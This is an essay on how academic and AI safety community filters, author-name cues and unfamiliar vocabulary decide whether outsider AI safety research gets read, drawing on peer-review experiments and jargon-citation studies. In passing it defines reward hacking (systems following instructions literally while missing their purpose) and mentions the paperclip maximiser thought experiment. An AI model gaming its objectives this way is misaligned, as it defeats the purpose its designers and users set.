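# How academic filtering and terminology affect whether outsider work on AI safety is read

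## What is outsider work on AI safety, and who decides whether to read it?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially systems much more capable than today's, from causing serious harm. People work on it in universities, in AI companies, in small non-profits and independently, and they write far more than any one person can read. So readers make most of their choices before reading a piece through, based on who wrote it, where it appeared and whether the opening lines sound familiar.

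Outsider work is research by someone without standing in the group they want to read it, so whether a piece counts depends on the audience. A statistics professor who posts a first essay on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place, is an outsider there, while a writer well known on LessWrong is an outsider to the editors of a statistics journal.

The groups involved include academic researchers in philosophy and machine learning (the branch of computer science behind current AI) and the AI safety community, a network of researchers, non-profits, funders and forum writers who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Everybody else is an outsider to both, including independent thinkers such as Forrest Landry, whose theory about the limits of controlling AI led to a dispute with AI safety researchers. Some professors belong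 fully to the AI safety community, and some of its best-known members have never held a university post.

A piece of research can fail to reach someone at six points. The reader has to find it, open it, read it, understand it, judge it and, if it holds up, cite it or build on it. That last step is uptake, meaning others' use of an idea in citation, criticism, replication or further work. Early failures are the hardest to learn from because they leave no trace. If nobody opened a paper, its author cannot tell whether the idea or the title was the problem. The main concern here is therefore finding, opening and reading.

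In a comment under Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023), a LessWrong post that urges AI safety researchers to write proper papers, one reader recalled showing LessWrong articles to people who work in machine learning. Some replied that they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others tried to read the text but could not work out what it meant. This is one person's recollection, but it describes two problems with different remedies, since some people needed a reason to start reading and others needed a different text.

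A filter is any rule or habit by which readers, moderators or editors set work aside before reading it in full. Desk rejection, in which an editor refuses a manuscript without sending it to reviewers, is a formal filter, and skipping work by unknown names is an informal one. Both rely on cues, which are features such as affiliation, format or vocabulary that a reader can check quickly and uses to guess quality. Good work that a filter turns away is a false negative. How much good work a filter turns away depends on the base rate, the share of submissions of a given kind that are worth reading. If one unsolicited manuscript in a hundred is worth reading, someone who opens none of them saves a great deal of time and commits one false negative per hundred.

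Vocabulary is an awkward cue for deciding what to read because it also affects how well readers understand the work. Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps between what a reader accepts and an author's claim. Private terminology adds steps. Restatement, or translation, means rewriting an idea in the concepts, format and citations of its intended readers.

### How the field began outside universities

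Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article based on interviews with researchers, many of today's most prominent people in the field say his writings, including his long Harry Potter fan fiction, drew them in. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, raised concerns about AI safety in academic work. His 2003 paper popularised the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that pursues making paperclips at the expense of everything else. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer that most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently. Meanwhile, the community grew up mainly outside academia, with its own terminology and canon, as Silva and Oduro (2026) describe in *Whose Safety?*.

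AI safety gained academic standing in the second half of the 2010s. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 as the landmark. In August 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and several thousand AI researchers signed the principles from a January 2017 conference at Asilomar. By then, machine learning researchers had begun to turn the philosophers' worries into technical problems. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract, and found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 (roughly 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (roughly 1,300). The category covered interpreting and securing highly capable systems as well as preventing catastrophe, so it probably includes many authors with no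 tie to MIRI or LessWrong.

### The channels

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences and philosophers mainly in journals. Both use peer review, in which a few specialists, usually unpaid, read the manuscript and advise the editors whether to accept it. In principle anyone may submit. LMU Munich's new philosophy journal, for example, covers decision theory and the philosophy of AI and charges authors nothing (*Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions*, 2026). People without a university affiliation still face small hurdles. The conference Algorithmic Learning Theory takes submissions through a website called OpenReview, where a new profile with an institutional email address becomes active at once, but a profile without one can wait up to two weeks for moderation (*Submission instructions*, autumn 2026 deadline). The conference accepts papers of any length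 but warns that reviewers may not read past page 12.

Even the fastest conferences take about three months, which Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, likened in an interview with Transformer to three years elsewhere. Machine learning researchers of every kind therefore post their papers on arXiv, an online repository for preprints, which are papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed. arXiv also filters submissions, and it recently changed its rules. Moderators check each submission, and people submitting to a subject area for the first time may need an established author to endorse them. People disagree about how hard it is for forum writers to get their work accepted. In the comments on Krueger's post, one person claimed that arXiv's moderators had said fairly explicitly that they did not want LessWrong posts. Another replied that the rejected pieces were hastily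 converted posts and that arXiv had accepted papers plainly from the alignment community.

LessWrong publishes posts immediately and anyone can read them, but its moderators review every new user's first submission. They reject some with an explanation and display the rejected submissions on a public page, as they announced in LessWrong's *Rejected Content Section*. LessWrong also forbids first-time writers from using any AI-generated text. According to a draft guide for newcomers, approval was more likely for writers who understood the site's "rationality fundamentals", the ideas in a long series of essays known as the Sequences. Moderators allowed strengths elsewhere to make up for a gap. Still, an academic who has a sound argument but does not know the Sequences faces much the same obstacle as a LessWrong writer submitting to a journal.

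The Alignment Forum is narrower. It opened in October 2018 as the successor to a forum from about 2015, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, and the LessWrong team runs it on the same database. Anyone can read it. The Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 Q&A page, put the membership at about 50 to 100. Members can post and comment without review, and they can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Doing good alignment work for a living is not enough to qualify for membership. An invitation is likely only after several members are excited about someone's writing.

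Non-members can post on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promotes the post to the Alignment Forum, or they can submit to the Forum directly. The Forum promises a decision on direct submissions within three days, and people can read the text on LessWrong in the meantime. In the discussion of *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a complaint from an applicant, a member of the team replied that they basically never invite anyone unless they trust the person and the person has a long record of good contributions. This strictly limits who can post directly but has only a mild effect on whose work is seen.

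Some work fits none of these places. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed publication, designed it for research that deserves closer checking than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference, for instance because it doesn't improve a score on an accepted benchmark. The journal's staff argue that forums are very fast, but that all but the most popular posts often go without deep expert review. The journal has begun by inviting selected papers and planned to open to everyone in October 2026. It will decline without review any position essay that lacks a strong technical or conceptual contribution. It also normally requires authors to have posted a preprint on arXiv or one of four other repositories, so an unknown author may have to get through a repository's screening before the journal will consider the paper.

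### How separate the communities are

Interviews in Transformer show that distrust and convenience affect both sides. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the old academic attitude to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers trained in the safety community ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. Within that community, Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his team, said that vetting a stranger takes extra work, whereas he can simply message someone he already knows. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect human-level AI within two years feel they cannot spend time writing papers.

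These are a handful of people, chosen for an article arguing a thesis about insularity, and several of them also describe attitudes softening. Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. The outlet also has a stake, since the article discloses that the outlet's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the field's largest funders.

Krueger's post is the usual source for why safety researchers stay out of machine learning venues. He had been urging people in the non-academic part of the community to publish there, and he reported three answers:

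- Everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.
- They did not know how to write machine learning papers.
- They were too busy with other things, and nobody wanted to do it.

Transformer presents these as the reasons such researchers tend to give. Krueger was more cautious, calling his text a "stylized recounting of a few conversations". He also added a cynical thought, that not publishing builds a moat around one's research because anyone who wants to enter the area has to talk to its owner. Commenters strongly disagreed. One pointed out that the posts are free for anyone to read, and another thought it far more likely that people exaggerate the burden of academic writing because they find it boring and frustrating.

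The better objection was that aiming for publication can reduce how much research gets done. One commenter, who had worked full-time on alignment for two years without a peer-reviewed paper on it, thought that aiming at a conference would halve the research output of some projects. He also believed that many more neuroscientists knew his ideas through direct contact than would have found them in journals. Another commenter replied that the first was unusually proactive, that engaging academics without peer-reviewed work is in many ways harder than publishing, and that early-career researchers, many of whom lack a PhD like his, struggle to be taken seriously without a record that academics can easily assess. Direct contact therefore seems to work best for people who already have some of the cues that academics look for.

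Most of the evidence is anecdotal, but Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured who writes papers with whom in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or on AI ethics, which is concerned with present harms such as discrimination. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and drew a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the set. Of the collaborations they counted, 83.1% were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. The within-group share was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors.

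The three percentages are consistent if they count only ties between authors assigned to either safety or ethics. That count would exclude the 2,328 authors, 51% of the network, whom Roytburg and Miller labelled "mixed". A single paper with keywords from both lists is enough for that label, so a mixed author may not really work in both fields, but the divide is still less stark than the headline figure of 83.1% suggests. Roytburg and Miller also found a modest separation when they measured distance. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connect, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random.

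The study cannot establish whether academics and the AI safety community ignore each other. Everyone in the sample had already published at an academic conference, and Roytburg and Miller excluded arXiv preprints and had no forum posts in their data. They therefore measured a divide between two groups that publish at the same conferences. The gap between conference authors and people who publish only on LessWrong is probably at least as large, but this sample cannot show that. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of attention, since a researcher can read another group's papers every week without ever writing one with them.

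## Why do researchers dismiss work before reading it?

Checking a new theory properly can take days, while glancing at it takes minutes. A hypothetical example shows how much time researchers save by judging work at a glance, and how much good work they can miss.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher receives 200 unsolicited theories, one of which is good, and each takes 10 hours to read in full. Reading them all to find the good one would take 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

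Suppose she instead glances at each theory for five minutes and reads in full only those that show a cue found in 80% of good theories and 5% of bad ones. The glances take about 17 hours. On average, she then reads about ten of the 199 bad theories, and she has an 80% chance of reading the good one. These full readings take about another 107 hours. In total, she spends about 124 hours for an 80% chance of finding the good theory, or about 155 hours per good theory found.

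If the cue passes only 40% of good work by outsiders, perhaps because it depends on affiliation or house style, she spends about 300 hours for each good outsider theory she finds. That is still far less than 2,000 hours, so filtering saves her time even though she misses most of the good outsider work.

| What the researcher does | Theories read in full | Total hours | Chance of finding the good one | Hours per good theory found |
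|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 200 | 2,000 | 100% | 2,000 |
| Uses a cue that passes 80% of good work | about 11 | 124 | 80% | 155 |
| Uses a cue that passes 40% of good work | about 10 | 120 | 40% | 300 |

The general formula is:

hours per good theory found = T + (g + T(1 − b)f) / (bs)

Here T is the time for a full reading, g is the time for a glance, b is the base rate, s is the share of good work that passes the cue, and f is the share of bad work that passes. With the numbers above, filtering beats reading everything once s exceeds about 6%, barely more than the 5% of bad work that passes. A cue can be almost useless at recognising good outsider work and still save a researcher a great deal of time, so her workload gives her very little reason to look for a fairer one.

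Going back for what she missed would also take her a long time. With the 40% cue, her reject pile holds about 190 theories and has a 60% chance of containing the good one. Reading the pile would take 1,900 hours, which averages more than 3,100 hours per good theory found.

The example counts only the reader's hours and leaves out the harm from missing a good theory. In AI safety, that harm could be very great if the theory is about how to avoid a catastrophe. But high stakes alone don't help her choose which of the 190 to read, and people with bad theories can claim high stakes too.

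### When readers share a cue

If one researcher wrongly rejects a good theory, it does little harm as long as somebody else reads it. Suppose five researchers each receive a good theory and each has a 40% chance of reading it. If they judge it by independent cues, the chance that all five reject it is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%, so at least one of them reads it 92% of the time. If they all use the same cue, they make the same decision about every theory, so the chance that anyone reads this one stays at 40%, even with fifty researchers. The five spend about 600 hours in total either way.

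A commenter under Krueger's post recalled that machine learning people had dismissed a LessWrong author because they had never heard of him. They were treating other people's silence about him as information about his work. If those other people had skipped him for the same reason, nobody had judged the work at all.

Peer review offers some evidence that authors' names act as a shared cue. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a comparison of single-blind review, in which reviewers can see who wrote a paper, with double-blind review, in which they can't. Reviewers' ratings of the same paper varied significantly more when the names were hidden. The finding fits two explanations. Prestige may pull reviewers towards the same verdict, or an author's record may be real evidence about the paper that they all take into account.

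Whether researchers dismiss work before reading it may also depend on the venue. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* describes a field experiment on 530 conference submissions. Blinded and unblinded review were both moderately reliable, but only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both.

Disagreement between reviewers, usually seen as a defect of peer review, can help an unknown author, because a manuscript that one reader rejects may appeal to the next. Differences between academics and the AI safety community help in the same way. A professor might skip a writer without a university post, but she may do well on LessWrong if she knows the Sequences. Someone who lacks the signals that either group looks for doesn't get this second chance.

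### Experiments with authors' names

The sociologist Robert Merton told a story about Lord Rayleigh, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904. Rayleigh's name had somehow come off a manuscript, and a committee rejected it as the work of a "paradoxer", an old word for a crank. When the committee learned who had written it, they found that the paper had merits after all. Simcoe and Waguespack describe their study in *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (2009) as a large-scale replication of this accident.

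They used records from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary body of engineers and computer scientists that writes the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and in the early 2000s about 80 new or revised manuscripts arrived each week. Staff announced each one by e-mail with its title, authors and abstract. When staff were busy, typically just before one of the three yearly meetings, they shortened the list of authors to "et al." or left names out. Readers could still find the full list on the front page of the draft.

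Simcoe and Waguespack counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired an IETF working group, a job somewhat like a journal editor's. Their main sample was 3,719 drafts that people submitted on their own initiative between 2000 and 2003. In about 127 of these, "et al." in the announcement hid a chair's name. Drafts sent in the pre-meeting rush might be less polished or get less attention whoever wrote them, so Simcoe and Waguespack also measured how much worse drafts did when "et al." hid only non-chairs' names. They subtracted that difference from the gap between chairs' drafts with hidden and visible names.

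When e-mail announcements showed every author's name, about 5.5% of drafts without a chair as an author were published. A chair's name raised the rate by 10 percentage points, but 6.6 of those points disappeared when the announcement hid it. About two-thirds of the advantage of a prominent author therefore came from people seeing the name in the e-mail. The version published in 2011, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts the share at up to three-quarters.

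A chair's draft also received less attention when the announcement left out the chair's name. Participants discussed it on fewer mailing lists, and its authors submitted fewer revisions. The number of e-mail replies fell too, but that drop could be chance.

The measure of status is crude. When Simcoe and Waguespack also accounted for authors' earlier publications at the IETF, hiding a chair's name made no further difference to a draft, though hiding the name of an author with a long publication record still hurt it. Readers may have been reacting more to authors' past work than to their rank.

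The name effect disappeared in a separate group of 1,326 drafts that working groups had taken on, often by commissioning them. Of these, 47% were published, compared with 7% of the individual submissions. If published drafts count as good and a reading takes 10 hours, as in the worked example, reading every working-group draft takes about 21 hours per success, and reading every individual draft takes about 145. Simcoe and Waguespack argue similarly that people screened individual drafts by name because so few succeeded that giving each one much attention wasn't worth the time.

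*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) tested a similar choice in a controlled experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. Before reviewing begins, programme committee members look through the submissions and bid for those they want to review. Tomkins and colleagues randomly split the committee into two groups of 121. One group saw the authors' names beside the titles and could click through to their affiliations, while the other saw only titles and abstracts. The final set contained 500 papers.

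Reviewers who saw authors' names bid for an average of 19.9 papers, compared with 24.9 for reviewers who did not. Their bids also leaned towards well-known institutions. Papers from the top 50 computer science universities were roughly 13% more likely to get a bid, and papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook were roughly 17% more likely. Famous authors had no clear advantage at this stage, and neither did papers written mainly by academics. The result for academics is mildly encouraging for people outside universities, although many of the non-academic authors probably worked for large technology companies.

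Tomkins and colleagues found much larger differences in the reviews. When papers were of similar quality, as judged by reviewers who saw no names, reviewers who saw names had 1.58 times the odds of giving a favourable score if the paper came from a top university, 1.63 times if it had a famous author and 2.10 times if it came from a top company. Bidding may explain part of this, since the conference assigned papers partly according to bids. A reviewer who could see names may have bid on a paper because she already knew and liked the author's work.

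The third experiment avoids that problem. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Each invitation included the title and abstract and named Smith, Inoua or nobody, depending on the group. The paper had not been posted online, so the people invited could not look up who wrote it.

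Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper under the laureate Smith's name, 30.7% with no name and 28.5% under the unknown Inoua's. At this stage the famous name made people more likely to agree than either alternative, and the difference was statistically clear. The gap of about two points between Inoua's name and no name could be chance, so there is no good evidence that an unknown name put reviewers off.

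Huber and colleagues tested how names affect judgement by comparing reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author and then received one of three versions of the manuscript. Of these reviewers, 65% recommended rejection when the manuscript named Inoua, 48% when it named nobody and 23% when it named Smith. Unknown authors may get fewer readers, but the people who agree to read their work may be somewhat more lenient. Reviewers who accepted knowing the paper was Inoua's were less harsh than those who saw the name only after accepting, and the remaining difference from anonymous review was not statistically significant.

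An author's name seems to influence readers mostly before or during reading, and much less once they have formed a view. At a 2023 conference on theoretical computer science, reviewers learned who the authors were only after submitting their first reviews, which they could then change. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, reports that reviewers changed the overall score in only 7.1% of reviews, and that these changes had almost no relation to the rank of the authors' institutions. Some reviewers may have kept their scores because they disliked revising a written verdict.

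It is unclear how far these results apply to outsiders. Everyone in the three experiments had submitted properly formatted work to a professional body, and Inoua shared an institute with a Nobel laureate. The cues against a self-taught theorist with an unfamiliar vocabulary are probably stronger, but none of the experiments measured them or varied vocabulary.

Other studies of peer review disagree about people on the margins:

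- *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 71 computer science conferences and 21,535 articles. People new to a conference had a smaller share of its papers where reviewers could see names. This is a correlation, and newcomers may simply prefer to submit where names are hidden.
- An older experiment at the *American Economic Review* randomly assigned 1,498 papers to the two kinds of review. As Tomkins and colleagues summarise it, authors outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were.
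- When the Finnish Medical Journal began hiding authors' names, the share of invitations that produced a review hardly moved, from 67% to 66%, according to *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews*. This is an average over all authors, so a loss for the famous could cancel a gain for the unknown.

*The present and future of peer review*, a survey of the research, describes biases in peer review as highly sensitive to context, which fits these mixed findings. It also warns that small biases can accumulate into large disparities. A 13% difference in bids matters little by itself, but it matters more if the author meets a similar disadvantage again when a reviewer scores the paper and when other researchers decide whether to open it.

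### Written checklists

Most readers never write down the cues they use to dismiss work. Two scientists who received many claimed breakthroughs did list theirs, and they included both what the work says and how it is presented.

The mathematical physicist John Baez published *The Crackpot Index* in 1998 as a half-joking way to score supposed revolutions in physics. A theory starts with −5 points and collects more for each fault. Many of the faults concern presentation, such as writing a word in capital letters (5 points), opening with how long one has worked on the theory (10) and comparing oneself to Galileo (40). Others concern content, such as each logically inconsistent statement (3) and each new term used without a proper definition (10). The heaviest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without giving any concrete testable predictions.

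Baez's crackpot index adds more points for a word in capitals than for a contradiction. Nobody should take these weights literally, but they do resemble the way a hurried reader works, because capitals are visible at a glance, while finding a contradiction requires following the argument. Even some of the items about content depend on consensus. Baez gives a point for every statement that is widely agreed to be false, so a correct theory that overturned accepted physics would collect several.

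The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a more practical list in a 2008 blog post, *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough Is Wrong*. He wanted to decide whether a claimed proof of a famous result deserved his time. His first sign is that the authors didn't use TeX, the typesetting system in which mathematicians write their papers. This sign concerns only presentation, and Aaronson named two exceptions, David Deutsch and Lov Grover, both important figures in quantum computing. Long passages about practical consequences or philosophical implications also count against a paper.

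Most of his other signs test content:

- The authors misunderstand the question.
- The method would also prove something much stronger, perhaps something false, and the authors don't discuss it.
- The method conflicts with a known impossibility result that the authors never mention.
- The techniques look too weak for the problem.

If a paper doesn't build on earlier work, that can be a sign of either kind. The author may have missed results that refute the paper, or may simply not know which names to cite.

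Aaronson's content tests are useful because an expert can apply them without checking the proof line by line. If a method would also prove a statement that everyone knows to be false, there is a mistake somewhere. These tests depend on settled results, and mathematics has many. Much of the theoretical work on AI safety concerns systems that nobody has built, so readers have fewer settled results to test a theory against and are more likely to judge it by manner and reputation.

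A slower test of content can still be worth the time. In the invented example, suppose the researcher replaces her five-minute glance with a one-hour check of the central claim. The check passes 80% of good work, whoever wrote it, and only 1% of bad work. She then spends about 228 hours on the pile, nearly twice as long as with the cue that works badly for outsiders, but she finds the good theory 80% of the time instead of 40%. That averages about 285 hours per good theory found, slightly less than the 300 hours with the cue. However, she has to find the extra hundred hours, and a one-hour check has to exist.

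### Cues that confirm themselves

The most serious objection to filtering by cues is that readers never find out when a cue is wrong. In the example, the researcher learns something about the ten or so theories she reads and nothing about the 190 she doesn't. If one theory in 200 is good and her cue passes 40% of good work, her reading will look almost exactly as it would if one theory in 400 were good and her cue passed 80%. In both cases she reads about ten bad theories per pile of 200 and finds a good one in two piles out of five. She may conclude that outsiders rarely have anything to offer when she is turning away most of their good work, and reading more theories that pass the same cue won't correct her.

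Attention can also make a cue more accurate. At the IETF, a draft with a visible prominent author drew wider discussion and went through more revisions. Comments and revisions improve a draft, and Simcoe and Waguespack suggest that status may affect the quality of people's work in this way. An author whom readers ignore gets no comments, so her next draft has the same faults. Readers who later compare the two authors will see a real difference in quality that their own choices helped produce.

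Simcoe and Waguespack tried to check whether the IETF's reliance on names was justified. If chairs were held to a lower standard, their published drafts should on average have been worse and earned fewer citations. Later IETF publications cited the chairs' work considerably more, but that could be deference. Patents showed no clear difference. Academic articles cited the chairs less in one analysis and showed no clear difference in another. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that names did convey information about quality. But their test covers only published drafts. Work that was abandoned because nobody opened it has no citations to count, so even if the published drafts were about equally good, the test can't show how many good ones the IETF lost.

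The usual reply is that all this is true, but no reader can lower the bar alone. If the researcher in the example starts reading her rejects, she alone spends the time, more than 3,100 hours per good theory found, while everyone in the field shares the benefit. Her colleagues will still judge anything she finds by the old cue, so she has to use up some of her own reputation to get them to look. She'll probably also receive more unsolicited theories once people hear that she reads them. So even someone who believes the filter is unfair can reasonably keep using it.

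This reply explains why individuals keep filtering, but it doesn't show that the filter works well, and readers could still test it together. The researcher could test her cue alone by reading five rejected theories chosen at random. That would take 50 hours, with less than a 2% chance of finding the good one, so she would learn almost nothing if she didn't find it. If a hundred researchers did the same with separate piles and pooled their results, they could expect to find one or two good theories and would have a first rough estimate of how often the cue fails.

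Members of the IETF's working groups acted together as readers by agreeing in advance which proposals deserved attention. For those proposals, a visible author name made no measurable difference. Some had begun as individual submissions, but working groups rarely adopted these, and the author first had to get a group interested.

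## Does unfamiliar vocabulary itself cost a paper readers?

The experiments with authors' names don't show what happens when someone describes a good idea in terms readers don't know. Unfamiliar terms can lose readers in four ways, which arise at different stages and need different remedies.

### Four ways to lose a reader

Unfamiliar terms can make a text harder to follow. Acronyms are an extreme case. UA has 18 different meanings in medicine, according to *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature*. A familiar word in an unfamiliar sense can be worse, because readers may not notice that they have misunderstood it. In AI safety, "alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, but machine translation researchers had long used the word for matching the words of a sentence with those of its translation.

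Unfamiliar terms also make work harder to find, since people search for the words they know. AI safety researchers use both "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for systems that follow an instruction literally but miss its purpose, so a search for one phrase can miss papers that use the other. Health researchers have the same difficulty with "knowledge translation", their name for getting research findings into medical practice. *A cross-sectional study of the number and frequency of terms* reports no consistent set of terms for it in health journals from 2006. Fewer than half of the known terms appeared in the articles about it.

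Unfamiliar vocabulary can also send a paper to the wrong reviewers. For its 2015 meeting, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference then called NIPS, asked authors for keywords and used them to assign reviewers. The organisers said they were not bound by the keywords, so a poor choice would not necessarily misdirect a paper. But if an outsider describes a control theory result in philosophical terms, the paper may well go to a philosopher who can't check the mathematics.

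Vocabulary can mark an author as an outsider. Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022) point out in *Words as Gatekeepers* that specialised vocabulary can signal legitimacy and expertise among members of a group. Homemade terms probably have the opposite effect. A reader may understand such a term and still conclude that its author hasn't read the literature.

Researchers could separate these problems by changing one thing at a time:

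| Problem | When it arises | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The text is hard to follow | During reading | Give half the readers a glossary, then test what everyone understood |
| Searches miss the paper | Before anyone opens it | Add the standard terms as keywords, leave the text alone and count how often people find it |
| The wrong reviewers get it | At assignment | Send both wordings to the same reviewers, then compare with the normal assignment |
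| The words mark a non-member | When readers decide whether to open or trust it | Compare two equally clear terms, only one of which the field uses |

The last test is the hardest to run, because people in a field usually understand its own terms fastest. If a homemade term lost fewer readers under a respected author's name, that would be indirect evidence that such terms put readers off partly by marking the author as an outsider, since a famous name can reassure readers that the author belongs but doesn't make the term easier to understand.

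### Jargon and citations

Most available research skips these distinctions and compares how much jargon papers contain with how many citations they later receive. In the best-known example, *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, Martínez and Mammola (2021) studied 21,486 articles from cave research, a field that draws on several disciplines whose members often disagree about terms. They took about 1,500 words and acronyms from the glossaries of textbooks and review articles, according to Science's *Want other scientists to cite you?* (2021), and calculated what share of each title and abstract these made up.

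Papers with a larger share of jargon received significantly fewer citations, after adjusting for the papers' age. The drop was steep once jargon reached 1% of the abstract, or two words in an abstract of 200. The New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021) also reports that no paper with more than 450 citations had jargon in its title, but this means little unless one knows how many less-cited papers also had jargon-free titles.

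The word "reduces" in Martínez and Mammola's title implies causation, which a correlation can't establish. A paper describing one family of cave shrimps needs many technical terms and interests few people, while a paper that uses cave deposits to reconstruct past climates may need fewer terms and interest many people. Rewriting the shrimp paper in plain words wouldn't bring it as many readers as the climate paper.

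Martínez and Mammola found that papers with more jargon in their titles and abstracts were cited less, both in specialist cave journals and in multidisciplinary ones. If jargon mainly put off people who didn't know it, it should do less harm in journals whose readers know the terms. Perhaps geologists and zoologists who study caves don't know each other's terms even when they share a journal. But the pattern would be explained just as well if papers on narrow topics used more jargon and interested fewer readers.

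*Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science*, however, found that following half of the usual recommendations for abstracts, including those on brevity and clarity, was associated with significantly fewer citations.

Lucy and colleagues had a much larger sample, 12.0 million English abstracts from 2000 to 2019 in 293 subfields. They didn't rely on glossaries. They gave each word a score for how closely it belonged to a subfield:

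score = log(P(word | subfield) / P(word)) / −log P(word, subfield)

The numerator compares how often the word occurs in the subfield with how often it occurs in the abstracts and a sample of Wikipedia combined. The denominator scales the result so that 1 means perfect association and 0 means the word is no more common in the subfield than in the combined text. Lucy and colleagues counted any word scoring above 0.1 as jargon. "Treebank" scores 0.40 in natural language processing.

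They also scored word meanings. They used a language model to generate substitutes for a common word in each sentence where it appeared, then grouped the uses with similar substitutes. For "bias", the model generated "skew" in statistics, "charge" in optoelectronics and "preference" in cognitive psychology. This method can detect ordinary words with specialised meanings, which a list of rare words would miss.

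Lucy and colleagues then compared the jargon in papers published between 2000 and 2014 with the citations those papers received over the next five years. They adjusted for abstract length, the numbers of authors and references, and the average citations of the journal or conference, among other things. A larger share of specialised words was associated with significantly fewer citations in nine of 19 fields and significantly more in six. The other four showed no clear relation.

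Their coefficients are easier to grasp as percentages. In this kind of model, a coefficient of −0.87 for computer science means that an abstract with ten percentage points more specialised words would have about 8% fewer citations, since e to the power −0.087 is about 0.92. The same conversion gives these figures for three fields in which people work on the theory of AI safety:

| Field | Ten points more specialised words | Ten points more specialised meanings |
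|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 8% fewer citations | 7% more |
| Philosophy | 9% fewer | 24% more |
| Mathematics | 13% more | 15% more |

These differences are modest for such a large change in vocabulary, and they don't support a general rule that jargon reduces citations. In mathematics, papers with more jargon tend to be cited more.

The results were more uniform when Lucy and colleagues looked at which subfields cited a paper. Their index rises when citations come from more subfields, are spread more evenly among them and come from subfields that are less alike. Papers with more specialised words tended to score lower in all 19 fields, including mathematics. Papers that used more words in specialised senses tended to score lower in 13 fields and slightly higher in philosophy. The index covers only papers cited by at least two subfields, so it mostly leaves out papers that were never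 cited outside their own subfield.

Many authors seem to adjust their vocabulary to their audience. In most fields, abstracts in six general journals, such as *Nature* and *Science*, contained less jargon than abstracts in specialist publications, and computer scientists and engineers reduced their jargon more than biologists did. Medicine and physics were exceptions. Lucy and colleagues suggest that biologists, and to some extent physicists, have long dominated the general journals. If so, researchers from other fields have to replace more of their terms there than researchers from the dominant fields do.

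### Two literatures and nobody reading both

The gaps in citation between fields can differ from the gaps in vocabulary. In *Finding Cultural Holes*, Vilhena, Foster and colleagues (2014) measured citations and vocabulary separately in papers from JSTOR, a large archive of academic journals. They grouped papers into fields by who cited whom, counted the phrases in each field's full texts and estimated how efficiently one field could communicate with another.

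Suppose, for example, that one field uses two terms equally often, but readers in another field expect the first term 90% of the time. A code designed for the first field needs 1 bit per term. A code designed around the second field's expectations needs ½ log₂(1/0.9) + ½ log₂(1/0.1), or about 1.74 bits. Communication between the fields is then 1/1.74, or about 58%, efficient, because readers see the second term half the time but expected it only 10% of the time.

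West, one of the team, describes the result as a map on which citations set the distance between fields and differences in language set the terrain. Lucy and colleagues report that phrases separated the biological sciences more sharply than the behavioural and social sciences. This measures how different the vocabularies are, but not how many readers those differences turned away, or whether fields stopped reading each other before or after their vocabularies diverged.

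Useful conclusions can go unnoticed when nobody reads across such a gap. In 1986 Don Swanson, who worked at a graduate library school, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes contract in the cold. Some researchers had written about how fish oil changes the blood, and others about how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's, but nobody had published the conclusion Swanson drew. In a follow-up paper in 1987, he compared 25 articles of the first kind with 34 of the second and found no references or other bibliographic clues that marked the connection.

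Doctors at Albany Medical College later tested fish oil in a double-blind trial of 32 patients, described in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took either 12 fish-oil capsules a day or an olive-oil placebo. Swanson reported that the doctors concluded the supplements might improve tolerance to cold and delay blood vessel contraction. The trial was small, but it supported a prediction Swanson had made entirely from other people's papers.

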